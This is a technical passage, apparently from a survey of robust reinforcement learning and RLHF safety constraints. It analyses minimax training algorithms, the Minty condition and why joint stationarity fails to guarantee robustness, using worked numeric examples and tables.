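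The combined objective is a poor measure of safety. With a multiplier of 1, an average reward of 1 and an average cost of 0.5, the objective is $-0.5$. If the reward rises to 2 and the cost to 1, the objective falls to $-1$, even though the responses have become more harmful and still break the limit. The objective at the current multiplier is also the worst case only if the multiplier has reached the correct end of its range. The paper doesn't report $\xi_{\max}$, so readers can't tell whether the range was wide enough to rule out policies that break the limit.

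Even a policy that meets the limit may produce many harmful responses, because the limit applies to an average. If half the responses have a cost of 3 and half have a cost of $-3$, the average is 0. The average measured in training may also differ from the true one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for not formally guaranteeing how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and replaces the constraint with one that should hold with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another follow-up to Safe RLHF constrains the whole distribution of costs.

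Most importantly, the multiplier enforces a known constraint, and the same reward and cost models score the responses in training and evaluation, so the experiment doesn't involve a misspecified utility. A test of robustness would need uncertainty about those models, which could be introduced by training with several plausible cost models and evaluating with held-out ones.

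## Training when several worst cases compete

Strong concavity in $\xi$ gives each policy a single worst case. Without it, several parameters can tie for the worst, as the targets 0.5 and 0.9 do at $p=0.7$, the corner of $\Gamma$ in the target-share example. Such ties are common at the optimum, because lowering the largest cost usually helps only until another cost matches it.

### Oscillation and lock-in

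An algorithm that always finds the worst target exactly and then takes a policy step of size 0.1 does not converge in this example. At $p=0.72$ the worst target is 0.5 and the slope is 0.44, so $p$ falls to 0.676. Now the worst target is 0.9 and the slope is $-0.448$, so $p$ rises to about 0.721. Further steps approach a cycle between 0.678 and 0.722, where the worst-case cost is 0.049 instead of 0.04.

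This oscillation is fairly harmless. With step size $\eta$, the cycle extends $0.2\eta/(1-\eta)$ to either side of 0.7, so smaller steps shrink the cycle. The average of the two policies is exactly 0.7.

Training goes much worse if the algorithm searches for the worst target by gradient ascent. The cost $(p-\xi)^2$ rises in both directions from $\xi=p$, so gradient ascent moves $\xi$ to the end of the interval on the same side of $p$ as its starting point. Suppose training starts at the robust policy, $p=0.7$, with $\xi=0.9$. The target stays at 0.9 as long as $p$ is below it, and the policy steps raise $p$ to 0.9, where the worst-case cost is 0.16. If sampling noise then pushes $p$ slightly above 0.9, enough ascent steps move the target down to 0.5, and the policy follows it there. Liu and colleagues warn that, as in this example, the search may stop at different local maxima depending on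 where it starts, and training may cycle among several regions.

### Anchors, predictions and corrections

Their second algorithm is meant for costs that are not concave in $\xi$. At the start of round $k$, the current policy parameters and utility parameter become an anchor, $(\theta_k,\xi_k)$. The algorithm then approximately solves

$$\min_\theta\max_{\xi\in\Xi}\Big\{f_\xi(\lambda_\theta)+\frac\sigma2\|\theta-\theta_k\|^2-\frac\sigma2\|\xi-\xi_k\|^2\Big\}.$$

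The two quadratic terms penalise the policy and the adversary for moving away from the anchor. Let $L_F$ bound how fast the joint gradient changes. If $\sigma$ is larger than $L_F$, the problem is strongly convex in $\theta$ and strongly concave in $\xi$, so it has exactly one solution. To approach it, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Prediction: from the current pair, step downhill in $\theta$ and uphill in $\xi$ on the anchored objective.
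2. Correction: go back to the pair before the prediction and step again, this time using the gradients at the predicted pair.

After $T_k$ repetitions, the result becomes the next anchor. At the end of training, the algorithm returns the result of a randomly chosen round.

*A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) notes that ordinary gradient steps can cycle even in two-player zero-sum games. The correction counteracts this rotation. For the cost $x\xi$, whose solution is $x=\xi=0$, an ordinary simultaneous step of size 0.1 ends 0.5% farther from the solution, while a prediction followed by a correction ends 0.5% closer. Methods that use this look-ahead are called extragradient methods.

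The anchors come from *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2020), which proves that repeated anchoring converges quickly when the interaction between the two players is strong enough, but may diverge when the interaction is slightly too weak. Liu, Rafique and Lin (2018) had already used the same structure of successive, easier subproblems in *First-order Convergence Theory for Weakly-Convex-Weakly-Concave Min-max Problems*.

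A fixed penalty around the nominal target changes the problem, as it did with the first algorithm. With a moving anchor, the penalty's gradient is zero once the pair stops moving, so any pair at which the algorithm stops is stationary for the original cost.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem measures progress by a residual $R$, the squared length of the projected gradient in $\theta$ plus that of the projected gradient in $\xi$. It is zero when the pair is jointly stationary, meaning that neither the policy nor the adversary can improve its own result to first order by a small permitted step. After $K$ rounds, the returned pair satisfies

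$$\mathbb E[R]\le\frac{2\sigma^2D^2}{K}+c\Big(\frac4\alpha+4\sigma\Big)\frac{1+\log K}{K},$$

where $D$ combines the diameters of the two permitted sets, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $c$ depends on how accurately the algorithm solves each round. The residual therefore falls at the rate $\log K/K$.

The proof first shows that the original gradient is at most the gradient left over in the anchored problem plus $\sigma$ times the distance moved in that round. The first part shrinks because the algorithm solves later rounds more accurately. To control the distance moved, Liu and colleagues assume the Minty condition: there is one fixed pair $(\theta^*,\xi^*)$ such that, for every permitted $(\theta,\xi)$,

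$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top g_\theta+(\xi^*-\xi)^\top g_\xi\ge0,$$

where $g_\theta$ and $g_\xi$ are the gradients of the cost at $(\theta,\xi)$. In words, wherever training has got to, a joint step downhill in the policy and uphill in $\xi$ never points away from $(\theta^*,\xi^*)$ on balance. Each round's squared movement is then at most the reduction in squared distance to that pair, plus a small error. The total reduction can't exceed $D^2$, so the average movement must become small. The proof never uses convexity in $\lambda$.

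Solving later rounds more accurately requires the number of runs per gradient estimate to grow with the square of the round number, so the total over $K$ rounds grows as $K^3$. Ignoring logarithms, getting the gradient's length below $\varepsilon$ takes a number of runs proportional to $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many runs. In *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size*, Pethick, Fercoq and colleagues (2023) avoid growing batches by keeping one step size fixed and shrinking a second one. It is unclear whether their method would work with nonlinear utilities, because gradient estimates for these are usually biased.

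The anchors don't improve the rate either, at least with exact gradients. According to *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022), extragradient methods already reduce the gradient's length as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps under the Minty condition, or $1/T$ for the squared length.

### How strong the Minty condition is

The condition is a strong assumption for a robust problem, although Liu and colleagues describe it as standard, because it implies that $(\theta^*,\xi^*)$ is a global saddle point. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out this implication in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*. Setting $\xi=\xi^*$ in the inequality shows that the cost never falls as the policy moves in a straight line away from $\theta^*$, so $\theta^*$ is the best response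 to $\xi^*$. Similarly, setting $\theta=\theta^*$ shows that $\xi^*$ is a worst case for $\theta^*$.

At a saddle point, the worst-case cost is the same whether the policy or the utility is chosen first. So if knowing the true utility in advance would lower the worst-case cost, the Minty condition fails. In the target-share example, a policy chosen after the target is known has zero cost, while the best policy chosen beforehand has a worst-case cost of 0.04. The condition therefore fails there, as it does in any task where the policy can match each possible target but not all of them at once.

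Two points are enough to confirm this directly. For the cost $(p-\xi)^2$, the left side of the condition is

$$2(p-\xi)\,(p+\xi-s),\qquad s=p^*+\xi^*.$$

The first factor is positive at $(p,\xi)=(0.51,0.50)$, so the condition requires $s\le1.01$. The factor is negative at $(0.89,0.90)$, so the condition requires $s\ge1.79$ there, and no reference pair satisfies both inequalities.

*Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020) gives a weaker version of the condition, which lets the joint step point away from the reference pair by an amount proportional to the squared length of the gradient. *Solving Stochastic Variational Inequalities without the Bounded Variance Assumption* (2026) calls this one of the weakest conditions under which anyone has proved complexity results for such problems. It also fails here, because as $p$ approaches $\xi$, the allowed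 amount shrinks with the square of $p-\xi$, while the violation shrinks only in proportion to $p-\xi$.

The same 2026 paper reports that a variation of the Minty condition holds for policy optimisation in reinforcement learning, but it can fail when an opponent is added. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2023) explains that even a simple two-player zero-sum Markov game, von Neumann's ratio game, violates the condition, although simulations suggest that related gradient methods still converge in that game.

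### Joint stationarity is not robustness

In the target-share example, a policy and a target are jointly stationary exactly when $p=\xi$. The policy then matches the target, so the adversary is at the least harmful target in the set. The robust policy, $p=0.7$, is therefore jointly stationary only with the target 0.7, which is its best case. It isn't jointly stationary with either of its worst cases, because the slope in $p$ is 0.4 at one and $-0.4$ at the other.

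The next table shows where the second algorithm ends up with $\sigma=5$ if it solves every anchored problem exactly. ($L_F$ is 4 here.)

| Starting pair (p, ξ) | Final pair | Cost at the final pair | Worst-case cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.80) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0.85, 0.80) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 0.16 |
| (0.75, 0.80) | (0.90, 0.90) | 0 | 0.16 |
| (0.70, 0.90) | (0.90, 0.90) | 0 | 0.16 |

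In the second row, the policy moves down towards the target while the target moves down away from it. Both move by 0.02 per round, so the distance stays at 0.05. After 15 rounds the target reaches its limit of 0.5, and the policy catches up. None of these runs improves on the nominal policy, and the last one starts at the robust policy and leaves it. The final cost is zero in every run, so a designer could not detect these failures from it alone.

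Even if the Minty condition held, it wouldn't solve this problem, because the theorem would still guarantee only a stationary pair. In the earlier example, an agent must go forward in two consecutive rooms, which it does with probabilities $x$ and $y$. Its cost, $-\gamma^2xy$, satisfies the condition with the optimal policy $x=y=1$ as the reference, since more forward moves never raise the cost. But the worst policy, $x=y=0$, is stationary, so a training run that starts there stays there.

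In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) attribute the difficulty to the order of play. Joint stationarity suits games in which both players move at once, but in robust training the adversary sees the policy before acting. They prove that the solution of such a sequential problem need not be a stationary point. Their local minimax criterion requires the adversary to be at a local maximum, which rules out every pair in the table. But local minimax points may not exist, and the criterion would also rule out the robust policy here.

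Limiting the adversary to small moves is no better. *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (2020) shows that when the permitted moves are small enough, a point that minimises the cost in both variables counts as an approximate local min-max point. The pair $(0.8,0.8)$ counts as one because an adversary that can shift the target by only 0.01 can raise the cost by only 0.0001.

Some newer methods don't need the Minty condition, but they too aim for joint stationarity. Dong and colleagues add a penalty that is zero only when the adversary is stationary, and run ordinary gradient descent on the sum. Under a local regularity condition, they reach a gradient norm of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ gradient evaluations. In one of their examples, a regression task where an adversary alters the labels, a stationary pair has a loss of 0 although the worst-case loss is 12.5. *Universal Gradient Descent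 Ascent Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (Zheng and Zhu, 2022) smooths both variables and eliminates cycling on four standard hard examples. Eliminating cycling makes training stable, but it doesn't ensure that the adversary has found the worst case.

### The feature-drift experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the second algorithm on feature coverage, where the cost is minus the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. The simulated environment had the same size and discount factor as the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Each state-action pair had 20 random base features, $\psi$, and a $10\times20$ matrix $W$ converted them into the ten features the agent should cover. Each row of the nominal matrix had a single 1 and picked out one base feature. The adversary could change $W$ by at most 1.0, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes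 in its entries.

Unlike the state shares in that experiment, the features here depend on the actions, so the policy can affect the nominal cost. But a radius of 1.0 makes the worst case the same for every policy. The adversary can change the single 1 in any row to 0, which moves $W$ by exactly 1.0 and turns one feature into a constant zero. The covariance matrix then has a row and a column of zeros, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. An eigenvalue of a covariance matrix can't be negative, so the cost can't exceed zero, and the exact worst-case cost is zero whatever the policy does. Every policy is therefore robustly optimal. (The printed set leaves out its own boundary. In that case the adversary can only get arbitrarily close to zero, but this is still true for every policy.)

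The agent could have learned something if the radius had been smaller. When the base features are uncorrelated and equally large, an adversary with radius $r<1$ can reduce the smallest eigenvalue to no less than $(1-r)^2$ times its nominal value, which is a quarter of that value at $r=0.5$.

Over 300 rounds and five random seeds, the recorded cost and the two anchored gradients fell and then levelled off. The cost can't start above zero, so it ended below zero. That is below the true worst-case cost, so the adversary in training had not found the worst case.

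Small anchored gradients are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the theorem concerns the original gradients. In the second row of the table above, the algorithm solves every anchored problem exactly, so the anchored gradients are zero from the first round, but the original gradients stay at 0.1 in both variables until the target reaches the end of its range.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, for two reasons. The first is that the smallest eigenvalue isn't smooth where it repeats. If a change of size $t$ turns two equal eigenvalues into $1+t$ and $1-t$, the cost is $-1+|t|$, which has a corner at $t=0$. Subtracting a quadratic anchor of any strength $\sigma$ leaves two peaks, at $t=\pm1/\sigma$, so the adversary's anchored problem isn't concave. Training is likely to reach such points, because a policy that raises the smallest eigenvalue tends to make it equal to the next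 one.

The second reason is that the Minty condition fails. The reference pair would have to contain a worst-case matrix, for example one that deletes the first feature. Suppose the adversary has shrunk the second feature to a small fraction $\tau$ of its size. Moving uphill then deletes the rest of the second feature, which leads away from the reference matrix, and the slope in that direction is proportional to $\tau$. The policy's slope is proportional to $\tau^2$, which is too small to offset the adversary's when $\tau$ is small.

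The experiment's settings also differ from the theorem's. Liu and colleagues used $\sigma=1.5$ and a step size of 0.03. If all the basic constants equal 1, the theorem as printed requires $\sigma$ above about 34,000 and a step size below about 0.0000036. Restoring the factor of $1-\gamma$ missing from the printed gradient changes these limits to about 1,700 and 0.00007, but the experiment still doesn't meet either one. The real constants may be much smaller than 1. The experiment also used six inner steps and batches of 256 runs in every round, whereas the theorem's schedule would make the last batch 90,000 times as large as the first.

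### Keeping several worst cases

If the uncertainty set is a finite list of parameters $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$, the adversary can choose weights instead of a single parameter:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w\ge0,\ \sum_iw_i=1}\ \sum_iw_i\,f_{\xi_i}(\lambda_\theta).$$

This leaves the worst-case objective unchanged, because the adversary can put all the weight on the worst parameter. But the cost is now linear in $w$, and therefore concave, so the theory in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) applies.

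For the targets 0.5 and 0.9, the slope in $p$ is zero when $p$ equals the weighted average of the targets, and the adversary is indifferent between them only at $p=0.7$. The only jointly stationary pair is therefore the robust policy, $p=0.7$, with half the weight on each target. The Minty condition also holds, because the problem is convex in $p$ and concave in the weights $w$. Replacing the single uncertain target with weights over two removes both problems.

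When the set is infinite, designers can build the list during training. They find the best policy for the current list, search the whole set for that policy's worst case, add that case to the list and repeat. In the next table, the list starts with only the nominal target of 0.8.

| Targets on the list | Best policy for the list | Worst cost on the list | Worst cost in the whole set | Target to add |
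|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | p = 0.80 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | p = 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.9 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | p = 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | none |

The third column is a lower bound on the robust optimum, because the list contains only part of the set. The fourth is the cost that the current policy guarantees. If the two are equal, the policy is optimal, a check that joint stationarity does not provide.

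An algorithm can also look for a step that lowers every near-worst cost at once, as Chen and colleagues do with corners of the uncertainty set. The tolerance, meaning how far below the highest cost a near-worst cost can be, has to shrink during training. At $p=0.72$, the costs for the two targets are 0.0484 and 0.0324. With a tolerance of 0.02, the algorithm keeps both targets, finds no step that lowers both costs, and stops too early. With a tolerance of 0.01, it keeps only the target 0.5 and continues towards 0.7.

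### Searching the whole set

All of this depends on finding the global worst case. Jin and colleagues analyse gradient descent that searches for it at each step. If each search finds a cost within $\epsilon$ of the worst, the expected squared slope of a smoothed version of $\Gamma$ falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, down to a floor of at most $4\ell\epsilon$. Here $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. With $\ell=4$, as in the target-share example, a search error of 0.001 can leave a slope of about 0.13.

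With fixed dynamics and costs that are convex in $\lambda$, a stationary point of $\Gamma$ gives a stronger guarantee than a stationary pair. If a policy's worst-case cost is above the robust optimum, every tied worst case has a lower cost at the robust policy. By convexity, shifting the policy's occupancy measure slightly towards that of the robust policy therefore lowers all of the tied costs together. The same change of policy works for every $\xi$, because $\xi$ doesn't affect where the agent goes. Chen and colleagues' proof lacked such a common direction, since each environment could require a different one. For tabular policies, if every state has some chance of being the starting state, every stationary point of $\Gamma$ is therefore a robust optimum, even at a corner. In this setting, the lack of concavity in $\xi$ only makes the worst case harder to find.

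That search can still be expensive. A grid with 100 values per parameter has a million points for three parameters and is hopeless for the 200 entries of $W$. The structure of a problem can reduce the work, however. The smallest eigenvalue is a minimum over directions $v$ of length one, and for a given $v$, a change to $W$ matters only through its effect on $v^\top W$. With $M=\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\psi(s,a)\psi(s,a)^\top$ and nominal matrix $\hat W$, the worst eigenvalue within radius $r$ is

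$$\min_{\|v\|=1}\ \min_{\|u\|\le r}\ (\hat W^\top v+u)^\top M\,(\hat W^\top v+u).$$

This involves 30 numbers instead of 200. For a fixed $v$, the search over $u$ is a convex problem that standard solvers handle reliably, so only the search over the ten-dimensional direction $v$ needs many starting points.
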